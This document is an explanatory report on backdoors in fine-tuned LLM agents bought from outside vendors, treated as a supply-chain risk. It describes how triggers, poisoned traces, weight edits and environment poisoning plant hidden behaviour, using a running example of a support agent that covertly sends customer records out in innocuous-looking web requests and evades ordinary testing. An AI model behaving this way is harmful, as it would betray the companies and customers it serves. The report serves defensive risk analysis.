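# Backdoors in third-party fine-tuned LLM agents as a supply-chain risk for enterprise software

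## What a third-party fine-tuned agent is and what a backdoor in it does

A language model with a backdoor works normally until a chosen condition, called the trigger, appears in its input. It then produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. Researchers first built these hidden behaviours into image classifiers and later into models that write text, where the harm was mostly limited to the text itself. Companies now connect language models to tools, so a model's output can run a command, open a customer's file or send data to another computer. A company that runs a model trained, fine-tuned or repackaged by an outside party may know very little about what went into it.

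### A support agent

A language model generates text in response to the text it is given. Its weights, which are numbers set during training, determine what it generates. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. This can produce a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads on top of the original model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

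An agent is a language model connected to tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines it more fully as a system that also keeps state from one turn to the next and plans towards a goal, but the tools matter most for a backdoor. The model is surrounded by a harness, which is ordinary software that supplies prompts, memory, tools, credentials (passwords and access keys) and the rules about which actions need a person's approval.

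A retailer might buy a customer-support agent from a vendor that fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of support work. The agent reads incoming tickets, can query customer records, and can send web requests, for instance to ask a courier where a parcel is. When a ticket arrives, the harness gives the model a context containing standing instructions, a list of the tools with the form each request must take, and the ticket. The model responds with either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up the orders of customer 4417". The harness runs the call, adds the result to the context, and sends the updated context back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final reply.

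*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as this closed loop of model, harness and executor. It adds that the calls run with the harness's privileges, which are often the same as the user's. The model in the example never holds the database password and doesn't need it, because a well-formed request is enough.

Real products have a similar structure. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) presents a new model for its support agent, Fin, and argues that open-weight models are now good enough for high-quality specialised training to make them superior at a particular job. VentureBeat reported that Intercom trained the model on years of its own customer-service data, that Fin resolves two million queries a week, and that the company declined to name the underlying open-weight model. Nothing suggests a backdoor in Fin, but a customer who wanted to trace the model's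 ancestry would not know which model it was built on.

### Who controls each stage

Different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development, according to a taxonomy of attacks on generative AI from the US standards institute NIST (2025). *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) divides the making of an agent into choosing a base model, gathering data and fine-tuning. An agent that a company buys is then packaged and deployed.

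The base model's developer trained it on a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. The support vendor chooses the base model but has almost no say over what that model learned.

Next the vendor needs traces, which are recorded sequences of what an agent observed and what it did in response. A trace might contain a ticket, the agent's lookup, the record that came back, and the agent's reply. The vendor can have its own staff produce traces, buy them from a data supplier, take them from a public repository, or record a stronger "teacher" model working through tasks. If it records a teacher, the owner of every web page or tool the teacher uses gains some influence over the data.

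The vendor controls the fine-tuning, including the traces, the method and when training stops. Anyone with write access to the vendor's machines shares that control, with or without the vendor's knowledge.

To package the model for others to run, the vendor may merge the adapter into the base model or compress the weights, and then upload the resulting checkpoint, a saved file of weights, to a public hub. Other people can do the same with the vendor's files. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that the checkpoint people run is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged derivative of the original release. The package also contains a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor in this template rather than in the weights.

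The retailer controls the model once it is deployed. It installs the model in a harness, writes the standing instructions, grants access to the customer records and decides whether outgoing requests need approval. Syros and colleagues accordingly assume that the attacker cannot choose the victim, the harness or the machine after publishing the model. This limits the attacker, but less so with a support agent, because anyone can submit a ticket. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by this route, in which a provider releases a backdoored model, an organisation uses it to process emails and support tickets, and the attacker later files an ordinary-looking ticket that contains the trigger.

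### Three ways a backdoor gets in

The provider may be malicious. It controls the training, so it can insert a backdoor deliberately, test it until it works and publish the model with an attractive claim about its abilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adversary who uploads such a model to an open repository. Someone who alters a well-known model and uploads it again is also a provider.

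An honest provider may suffer a break-in, or employ somebody who abuses their access. Zeng and colleagues include insiders with write access to the weights among their attackers, and their method edits the finished weights directly, with no poisoned training data. An auditor who went through the vendor's traces one by one would then find nothing wrong. (Intruders at SolarWinds and a rogue maintainer of xz-utils tampered with trusted software in a comparable way.)

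Or the provider may be honest and secure but train on poisoned data, in which someone has placed harmful examples to teach the model an unwanted behaviour. For example, a supplier of traces could include recordings in which the trigger appears and the agent then leaks a record. Boisvert and colleagues describe a less direct route, which they call environment poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool output that the teacher agent will encounter, without ever touching the dataset. If the teacher follows them, the recording of its mistake becomes a training example. Boisvert and colleagues also consider a vendor whose own data is clean but whose base model already had a backdoor when the vendor downloaded it.

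For the retailer, the main difference between these cases is that a malicious vendor lies when it vouches for the model, while a compromised or poisoned vendor is sincere but wrong. Questionnaires and references from other customers test honesty at best, so they offer little protection against an honest mistake.

### The conditional policy

A policy, in this context, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the outputs a model might produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

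$$
p_\theta(y \mid x)=\begin{cases}p_\theta^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x\\[2pt] p_\theta^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. If the input contains the trigger, the model's outputs follow the attacker's target policy, *p*ᵗ. Otherwise, they follow the baseline policy, *p*ᵇ, which is the model's normal behavior. For the support agent, *x* covers the standing instructions, the ticket and every record or web page the tools have returned so far, so the trigger can arrive through any of them. The output *y* includes tool calls as well as replies to customers.

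Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes the trigger more broadly, as a test on the conversation, tool results, stored memory and harness configuration taken together. A trigger can then be a topic, a date, the name of a connected tool or a state that builds up over several turns. Nobody can test every combination. Because the trigger can depend on tools, memory and configuration, testing a model in a plain chat window cannot certify how it will behave inside a harness.

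The formula covers only the model. Matsuoka lists five conditions that must all hold for a leak: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger occurs, the agent has the authority to act, the network lets data out, and the attacker can receive and decode it. The retailer supplied the access, the authority and the network route when it connected the agent to customer records and the web. If it removes any of the three, the leak fails, even with the backdoor still in place.

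*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models built in the laboratory that closely resemble the support agent. When triggered, they read stored information about the user and then send it out in a request that looks like a search. The training set also contained matching examples without the trigger, so that the models would otherwise behave normally.

### Three rates

A trained model only approximates the formula, and three rates measure how well. The attack success rate is the share of cases with the trigger in which the agent performs the attacker's action. The false trigger rate is the share of cases without the trigger in which it does so. The task success rate is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly. Syros and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harness also accepts the call, which is sensible because a malformed request has no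 effect.

Suppose the retailer tries the vendor's agent on 1,000 old tickets. It resolves 820, a task success rate of 82 per cent. The agent now in use resolves 780, so the vendor wins the contract. Suppose also the model has a backdoor, and somebody who knows the trigger runs 100 tickets with the trigger in them. The agent sends customer data out in 97 of them, an attack success rate of 97 per cent.

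These figures do not conflict, because they come from different tickets. None of the 1,000 old tickets contained the trigger, so the trial did not test the attacker's half of the formula, and a clean model of equal skill would have scored the same 82 per cent. Even if the trigger were a phrase that appeared by chance in one ticket out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tickets would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including it. If the trial did include it, the agent might leak the record and still resolve the ticket, and the retailer would count that as a success.

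Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned tool-using agent further, rewarding it only for completing tasks. Task success rose from 35.4 to about 45 per cent, while attack success stayed at 99.6 or 99.7 per cent throughout.

Ordinary use is more likely to expose a high false trigger rate. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a company with 2,000 tickets a day would have about two leaks a day without the trigger, and anyone watching the outgoing requests might well notice them. An attacker therefore has good reason to keep the rate as close to zero as possible.

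### Other attacks that look the same from outside

Several other attacks can cause the same leak, and Matsuoka observes that people often conflate them. NIST separates the main ones by what the attacker controls, which is training data in data poisoning, the model's parameters in model poisoning, and documents or web pages that the model will read at run time in indirect prompt injection. In practice, the attacks differ in where the hostile part is and what the retailer would have to do about it.

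| Problem | Where it sits | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | The model or adapter | Replacing it with a known good version |
| Prompt injection | A ticket, web page or tool result | Clearing the context and quarantining the source |
| Poisoned memory | Notes or documents that the harness reloads in later sessions | Rebuilding the store from trustworthy records |
| Malicious plugin | An add-on to the harness | Uninstalling it, rebuilding the system and changing every credential within its reach |
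| Malware in a model file | Program code that runs when a computer loads the file | A safe file format and ordinary malware response |
| Hosted provider keeping data | The provider's own servers | Contract terms, or running the model in-house |

Prompt injection is the attack most easily mistaken for a backdoor. An injected ticket contains a hostile instruction, such as one to send the customer's record to an outside address. Zeng and colleagues explain that the content that triggers a backdoor in the weights can be benign, because the unwanted behaviour is already in the model when the ticket arrives. A filter that searches for hostile instructions may therefore catch an injected ticket, but it would miss one that triggers a backdoor just by mentioning, say, a certain product.

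Malware in a model file is a more conventional problem than a learned backdoor. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run ordinary code when the model loads, and existing security tools can scan for that code. Whether or not they find any, these scans don't show whether the model has a learned backdoor. If a hosted model's provider receives every prompt, it can keep them without a backdoor. A model on a machine without network access cannot send data out on its own, whatever its weights contain.

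Chu states as a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack localised at another. This seems broadly right for finding the malicious component, since scanning the weights will not reveal a poisoned memory. It would be too strong as a claim about preventing harm, because by Matsuoka's five conditions a block on outgoing requests stops the leak whatever caused it.

### Grading the evidence

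Claims about these attacks range from measured experiments to speculation, and Matsuoka sorts the evidence into four levels.

- Level A is a controlled construction: researchers build the backdoor or the leak themselves and measure how well it works.
- Level B is an observation of a real system or a released model that behaves insecurely as it stands, without proof of malicious intent or of how common the problem is.
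- Level C is a confirmed incident, such as a malicious artefact in circulation or a real compromise outside the laboratory.
- Level D is a hypothesis, where somebody asserts a capability or a motive without any reproducible observation.

Level C is the strongest evidence that an attack has happened in the real world, and Level D is the weakest evidence of any kind, so the letters don't rank evidence from best to worst. A Level A result can be very solid without being evidence of how many released models have a backdoor.

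Matsuoka assigns the levels to single steps of an attack and does not combine them into a level for the whole attack. If laboratories have demonstrated every step separately, each step is feasible, but the whole attack remains a constructed scenario until it has been observed from beginning to end in a single case. In material reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of the full chain under study, from a dormant implant to destruction across many machines. Parts of the chain had reached Level C, including malicious agent add-ons in public registries, though these are plugins and not backdoors in weights.

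Researchers obtained Level A evidence of the support agent's leak using synthetic user profiles and sandboxed tools. An accusation that a particular vendor had sold a retailer a model that leaks data this way would be Level D until someone examined that vendor's model and reproduced the behaviour.

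## How companies obtain agents and what access they give them

A backdoored model can harm a company only if the company runs it and has connected it to something worth stealing or damaging. Surveys give a rough idea of how many companies now run agents, but there is less evidence about where the models came from, and even less about what the agents are allowed to do.

### How many companies run agents

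The most direct figures come from the consultancy McKinsey's survey report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 per cent in 2025. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and that McKinsey weighted the responses by each country's contribution to world output.

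These are percentages of people describing their employers, so 40 per cent of respondents does not correspond exactly to 40 per cent of firms. Use in any one function was also low. Across organisations of all sizes, 12 per cent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11 per cent in knowledge management and 10 per cent in software engineering.

The US Census Bureau surveys a far larger sample, but it asks about AI in general. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable.

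The share of US employer businesses answering yes to the broader question rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison calculates an average of 40.7 per cent over the six surveys to early October. The Bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order. The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

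Retailers use AI less than most businesses do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 14 per cent of retail firms used AI in early May, compared with 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector.

Estimates of AI use also depend on whether one counts firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The highest figure for US businesses as a whole is from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Because many tools are free, counting only businesses that pay should if anything give a lower figure, so the gap probably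 reflects a different set of businesses.

Something similar may inflate McKinsey's numbers, perhaps because people at companies that use AI were more willing to answer. Nearly nine in ten of its respondents reported regular AI use in at least one function, more than twice the Census figure for firms with 250 or more employees. The rise from 27 to 40 per cent looks more reliable than the level, because Tinkoff and colleagues describe the two years' samples as similar enough to compare.

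Other counts of agents vary with the organisations studied. The monitoring company Datadog found agent frameworks, which are kits for building agents, at 18 per cent of its customers by early 2026, double the share a year before (Claw Times, 2026). In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its US small-business programme and found that 86 per cent used AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Only 18 per cent of those AI users had agentic AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports a much higher share, with at least 57 per cent of organisations having deployed some self-hosted agent technology. Wiz detects software present in a company's cloud systems, whether or not anybody relies on it.

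### Whose models they run

A few large laboratories handle most business use of language models, hosting the models themselves or through a cloud provider. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes an "emerging oligopoly", based on a survey of 100 very large companies. In Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, OpenAI has a 63 per cent share among the monitored customers, down from 75 per cent a year earlier, with Google and Anthropic gaining. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) put open-source models at 13 per cent of companies' AI workloads, down from 19 per cent six months earlier. The Wang and Menlo surveys both come from investors in AI companies (Menlo has a stake in Anthropic), and the Menlo figure is more than a year old, but Datadog's usage records also show that the big hosted models dominate.

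Wiz found that at least 63 per cent of the organisations it observed ran models on their own systems. This is compatible with Menlo's 13 per cent because Menlo counted workloads and Wiz counted organisations. A company that sends nearly all its work to a hosted model but also runs one small model inside a document scanner adds almost nothing to Menlo's figure and counts in full towards Wiz's. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz based its counts on anonymised configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments in 2025 and calls them lower bounds. The counts cover only the cloud environments Wiz observed and aren't an estimate for all companies.

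Among the organisations that host models themselves, 68 per cent got at least some of them bundled inside other companies' software, and 18 per cent got all of them that way. Those groups make up about 43 and 11 per cent of all the organisations Wiz observed. *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* suggests that some of them may not fully realise they run a model. In a 2025 Wiz survey, 87 per cent of respondents said they used AI services, and 25 per cent could not see which ones were running.

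Buying finished products makes this more common. Menlo Ventures (2025), in its December report on enterprise AI, found that companies had been split between building and buying a year earlier and now had more ready-made AI products in production. In the McKinsey survey, however, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because a coding agent let it build the same thing in-house. That removes a software vendor from the supply chain, but the company now depends on whoever trained the model that writes its code.

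Customers who buy a finished agent may not be told which model it uses. In the clearest case so far, Intercom chose not to name the model used in its agent, Fin, so customers can't look up that model's licence or any later report of a problem with it. It isn't possible to tell from one company how common this practice is.

The developer's name alone is not enough to judge whether a model is safe. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that somebody may have modified or repackaged an open-weight model before a company receives it, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The same article cites researchers at the security company F5, who point out that developers of open-weight models usually do not disclose their training data.

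None of the figures above covers only agents whose model was fine-tuned by an outside party. Menlo's 13 per cent leaves out products like Fin if the customer thinks of them as just software, and it includes unmodified models that a company downloaded straight from the developer. Wiz's 63 per cent includes models that have no tools and so are not agents. The number of modified models on public hubs would not show how many businesses use them, because many uploads may never reach a business. Nobody has measured the share of companies that use agents fine-tuned by an outside party, but it is probably well below the share that use agents of any kind.

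### What the agents can reach

An agent is generally more useful to a company when it can access more tools and data. Wiz's researchers found that companies mostly use agent frameworks to automate software development, connect models to outside tools and run workflows across several services. They found servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, in at least 80 per cent of cloud environments. In about 5 per cent of those environments, at least one MCP server was open to the internet.

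Coding agents often have the widest access. One that runs on a developer's laptop can typically read the source code, execute commands and use any access keys stored there. Thirty-one per cent of McKinsey's respondents at large companies said their organisation was scaling such agents. Wiz found coding assistants, which are more limited and respond to a developer step by step, in at least 71 per cent of organisations. Developers had usually installed these themselves, and some had chosen little-known tools that no central team had reviewed.

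An attack on Nx, a tool that developers use to build software, shows what attackers can do with this kind of access. According to SiliconANGLE's account of the Wiz report, attackers tampered with Nx and then used AI command-line tools on the compromised machines to look around and collect credentials. The tools included Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. The attackers got in through the tampered software, not through a backdoor in any of those models, and used the access that the tools already had. A backdoored model in the same position would have had that access from the day the developer installed it.

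Wiz notes that companies may have to give agents broad privileges or sensitive data for the agents to do their jobs. This becomes dangerous when the same agent can also read untrusted material and reach the internet. Wiz is discussing prompt injection, but this combination also meets most of Matsuoka's conditions for a leak through a backdoor.

It is less clear how often agents work unattended. McKinsey's definition requires that an agent be able to act autonomously, but a person may still have to approve its actions. Companies have a strong economic reason to skip that approval. If the retailer's support agent handles 2,000 tickets a day with three tool calls each, and a supervisor needs ten seconds to check a call, the checking takes nearly 17 hours a day. That is about two full-time jobs, spent mostly on approving harmless lookups. A retailer would be tempted to let lookups through automatically,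 and perhaps courier requests too.

Formal rules on AI seem to lag behind its use, at least in small firms. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune. The owners surveyed were graduates of one training programme and don't represent all small businesses, and the figure covers policies for staff rather than limits on an agent's permissions. Tinkoff and colleagues found that companies with the largest reported gains from AI, about 6 per cent of respondents, were much more likely than the rest to be working on the risk of unauthorised or unintended actions.

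### Three things that multiply the damage

A backdoored agent can do more harm than a backdoored chatbot because the company has delegated authority to the agent, a provider can sell the same model to many customers, and every copy can fail under the same condition.

The harm a backdoored support agent can do depends on its access. Suppose the retailer first gives the agent read-only access, so it can look up any customer's orders and write replies but can't send web requests. An attacker who knows the trigger files a ticket containing it, and the agent looks up another customer's record. The data can leave only in the agent's reply, which goes to the attacker as the person who filed the ticket. The theft is slow, since the attacker has to file a new ticket or message for each reply, and it leaves the stolen records visible in the retailer's message history. If the lookup tool returned only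 the verified sender's orders, the attacker would learn nothing new.

Now suppose the retailer adds permission to send web requests, so that the agent can ask couriers about parcels. When the trigger appears, the agent can put a customer's record into a request to a server that the attacker controls and then write a perfectly normal reply. The attacker no longer needs to file a ticket. The trigger could be a topic that real customers happen to raise, and each time one of them does, that customer's data leaves. If one ticket in 10,000 contains the trigger and the agent almost always responds to it, a retailer with 2,000 tickets a day has a leak about every five days, with no further work by the attacker. Permission to issue refunds or change delivery addresses would allow theft as well. (Limits on these permissions are an important defence, though they also limit what the agent can do for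 the retailer.)

If the vendor sells the same model to 300 retailers of that size and all of them grant the same permissions, the one backdoor causes about 60 leaks a day in total. Buying a second agent from a different vendor spreads a retailer's risk only if the two models have different ancestors. If both vendors started from the same compromised base model and the backdoor survived their fine-tuning, both agents contain it. The retailer can't check whether the models share a base if the vendors won't name it.

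Shared models also turn many separate risks into a single large one. If each of the 300 retailers has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of a serious leak through an employee's mistake, about three will have one in a typical year, and a year with 30 is practically impossible. If there is instead a 1 per cent chance each year that an attacker uses a backdoor in the model they all share, the expected number of victims is still three, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 300. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, rises from about 1.7 retailers to about 30. If the trigger is a date, all 300 leaks could happen on the same morning, and every retailer would need help from the same vendor at once.

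AI products have already had shared failures, though from accidental flaws. In September 2025 Wiz looked at platforms that build applications from plain-language descriptions. About one in five of the organisations using them had applications with systemic security weaknesses, such as missing authentication, which Wiz traced to patterns and defaults that the generated applications shared. A common source can also make problems easier to fix. Wiz worked with some of the platforms, including Lovable, to improve their safeguards, which reduced the problem for many customers at once. The host of a backdoored model could likewise replace it for everyone, but customers who had downloaded the model would each have to learn of the problem, find every copy and replace it.

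Evidence is mixed on whether companies rely on one model or several. Wiz found that 42 per cent of organisations depend on a single managed model (one that a cloud provider hosts for them), while Datadog found that more than 70 per cent use several models. Datadog's figure comes from customers that monitor their AI applications closely enough to send it usage data, who are likely to be heavier and more experimental users.

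### Exposure and prevalence

All of these figures measure exposure, the number of companies that could be harmed if a model they ran had a backdoor. A survey of companies can't measure prevalence, the share of models that have one. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent on a different model from an outside provider. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, about 100 of the companies are running a backdoored model, but if one in a million does, probably none of them is. The survey answers would be the same in both cases, because respondents can report only what they know and a well-made backdoor doesn't change the agent's ordinary work.

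The rise from 27 to 40 per cent in McKinsey's figures therefore means that a backdoor could do damage in more places, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted one. To estimate how common backdoors are, researchers would have to examine a representative sample of the models that companies run, using a test with known rates of missed backdoors and false alarms.

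## How a backdoored model differs from backdoored software

Companies deal with a backdoor in ordinary software by reading the code, comparing versions, rebuilding the program, warning its users and installing a corrected release. Two well-documented attacks, on SolarWinds in 2020 and on xz-utils in 2024, show how well these steps work in practice. Each step has a counterpart for a model's weights, but the counterpart often reveals much less, mainly because people can't read weights the way they read code.

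### SolarWinds and xz-utils

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Intruders got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an Orion update in October 2019 contained the intruders' test code, and that by February 2020 they were inserting the real backdoor.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a hidden program on the build server that checked every second whether a build of Orion had started. When a build started, the program replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original after the build finished. It also checked that the original file was the one it expected, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate. SolarWinds then signed the finished build and sent it to customers as a normal update.

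The backdoor lay dormant on a customer's system for up to two weeks before fetching commands, which could transfer and run files, according to the technical analysis hosted by Google Cloud. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update. The attackers pursued only a smaller group of valuable targets, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. The discovery therefore began with the attackers' actions against a victim, about nine months after they inserted the backdoor.

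Cleaning up took longer than replacing one program because the intruders had moved from Orion into other systems. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) names Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the attacker and reports that federal agencies received emergency directives on how to respond. Extracts from the report, published by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022), show that several agencies still had work to finish in June 2021. Six agencies said they had not kept enough records to work out what had happened on their networks.

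The second attack was on xz-utils, free compression software that many Linux systems include. Andres Freund reported it to a security mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He explained that the backdoor came in two parts. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as sample files for testing. The line that started unpacking those files during a build appeared only in the packaged release archives, so anyone who read just the repository would have seen test files that nothing used. Freund thought the person who committed the files was probably directly involved, since that person had also discussed "fixes" for the errors the backdoor caused on several mailing lists.

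Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, had noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian Linux used too much processor time. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the library, and then to the release archives.

Red Hat catalogued the backdoor as CVE-2024-3094. The two affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, had mostly reached only pre-release Linux systems, so most users needed at most to return to an earlier version. In a reply to Freund, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned that earlier versions might not be safe either, because the attacker clearly had the project's signing key and could have altered older archives too. GitHub disabled the repository, which broke the links in Freund's report, and Alexander Patrakov (2024) reposted them with links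 to a surviving mirror.

### The same steps for weights

| Step | In the two software attacks | For a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Investigators traced the xz backdoor to an added line and two test files | Anyone with the file can read the numbers, but the numbers don't show what rule they implement |
| Comparing versions | The xz release archives contained a line that the repository lacked | Honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference proves little |
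| Rebuilding from source | A build of Orion on a clean machine, or of xz from its repository, would have lacked a working backdoor | Retraining is expensive, and it recreates any backdoor that came from the data |
| Listing components | A list shows which systems contain xz 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 | A list can show which products share a base model, if providers disclose it |
| Signing | The backdoored Orion component had a valid signature | A valid signature is equally compatible with a backdoor |
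| Issuing a vulnerability notice | CVE-2024-3094 identified two versions | A notice can identify one checkpoint, but derivatives are different files |
| Patching | Developers delete the malicious code | Nobody knows which numbers to change, so the usual remedy is a different model |
| Revoking | GitHub disabled the repository, but mirrors survived | A hub can delete a model, but downloaded copies and derivatives survive |

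The biggest difference is that investigators can't read a model's weights the way they can read a program. Once Freund suspected the library, he could unpack the hidden script and follow the program until he saw it intercept a function that the login server uses to check keys. An investigator who suspected the retailer's support agent would have a file of several billion numbers, with no readable instruction about customer records. Weight scanners look for statistical signs of a backdoor, but they don't recover a readable rule.

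Comparing two sets of weights has a similar limit. Fine-tuning may change almost every number in the model slightly, whether or not the vendor is honest. A single different number is enough to disprove a vendor's claim to have supplied an unmodified copy of a published model. But when a model is sold as fine-tuned, the retailer can't determine from the comparison whether the changes are the ones that make it better at support work.

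Rebuilding a model requires the training data, code, settings and random numbers used in training, and the computers to run it again. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses an alternative in which the provider proves mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure. The customer could check the proof with little computation, but producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also suits only a customer who specifies the procedure and rents computing power. The retailer buys the vendor's expertise and data, so it has no specification of its own to check the training against. Even a perfect proof would not help if the traces contained poisoned examples, because training correctly on those examples creates the backdoor.

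The delay that exposed the xz backdoor has no obvious counterpart in a backdoored model either. The xz backdoor added instructions that took time to run. Fine-tuning changes the values in a model but usually not the number of calculations, so a backdoored support agent would take as long to produce each word as a clean one. FireEye's method of finding its intrusion applies better to models, since stolen data still has to leave by a route the company can monitor. This works only if the company keeps the necessary records, which six federal agencies had not done.

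A vulnerability notice can identify a backdoored checkpoint by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. But if someone compresses that checkpoint or merges it with another, the new file has a different hash and may still have the backdoor. When xz was backdoored, users could check their version number, but users of a derived model would need to know which models it was made from or test for the behaviour themselves.

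Replacing a model doesn't undo what the old one did. If a backdoored agent sent a company's passwords to an attacker, the attacker still has them after the company switches vendors, so the company has to change every credential the agent could reach. The agencies affected by SolarWinds had the same problem on a larger scale.

### What is the same, and what is easier to contain

Both software attacks used a channel that customers trusted, and each put many organisations at risk through a single upstream compromise. A fine-tuned model also spreads from one vendor to all its customers. The SolarWinds attackers took no further action against most of the 18,000 customers. An attacker with a backdoor in a popular model could be equally selective, which would mean fewer incidents and fewer chances for anyone to notice the backdoor.

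Backdoored software can also have hidden conditions. The Orion backdoor had a delay, and Freund found that the xz build script added its backdoor only on certain Linux systems and only while building certain kinds of package. He thought the package condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. But the conditions were written in the script, so he could list them once he had it.

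A backdoor in a model's weights is easier to contain than one in software because it can act only through the harness. The Orion backdoor was a program running with Orion's privileges, and the xz backdoor ran inside a login server before the user had authenticated.

The retailer can therefore log, limit or refuse the support agent's tool calls without understanding the weights. This advantage shrinks as the tools become more general. If a tool can run any command, the agent needs only one permitted call to start an ordinary program, and that program could do whatever the Orion backdoor could do with the same privileges.

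### What signatures and bills of materials prove

To sign a model, the vendor hashes the file and combines the hash with a private key to produce a signature. The retailer uses the matching public key to check the signature against the file. The check fails if anyone has changed even one weight since signing, so a valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed these exact bytes.

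A vendor's signature on a model file protects a customer against an impostor who uploads an altered copy under the vendor's name, or an intruder who swaps the file on a public hub. It doesn't protect against a backdoor introduced before the vendor signs. A malicious vendor will sign its own backdoor, and a vendor that unknowingly trained on poisoned traces will sign the resulting model in good faith. If an intruder edits the weights before signing, the vendor will sign the edited version, much as SolarWinds signed compromised software. The attacker may also hold the signing key, as in the xz case. A signature is still useful after a backdoor is discovered, because it ties the file to a particular vendor and lets customers check whether they have that file.

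A vendor could also sign a record of the data and steps used to train the model. The signature would show who vouched for the record and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the record was accurate.

A bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. The xz attack shows why it has to include indirect components. The login server OpenSSH doesn't use the xz library directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH to work with the systemd package, and a systemd library depends on xz. A company that listed only the programs it had chosen to install would have missed this dependency.

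A component list for a model would cover the base model, the datasets, any adapters and perhaps the fine-tuning settings. If researchers later found a backdoor in the base model, the retailer could check within minutes whether its support agent was derived from it, without relying on a vendor that prefers not to disclose this.

The list is still only the vendor's account of what it used. An entry for 60,000 support traces from a named supplier would be just as accurate if 200 of them were poisoned. Editing the finished weights adds no component, so the list doesn't change. A bill of materials for Orion would have had the same weakness, because the attackers changed the contents of a component that belonged there. The retailer can check that a file matches the hash on the list, but it has no comparable way to reconstruct a complete list of training data from the weights.

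### What testing can miss

If nobody can read the rule in the weights, the natural alternative is to run the model many times and see what it does. Suppose the trigger occurs in a fraction *q* of the inputs a tester uses, and the tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is

$$
P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}
$$

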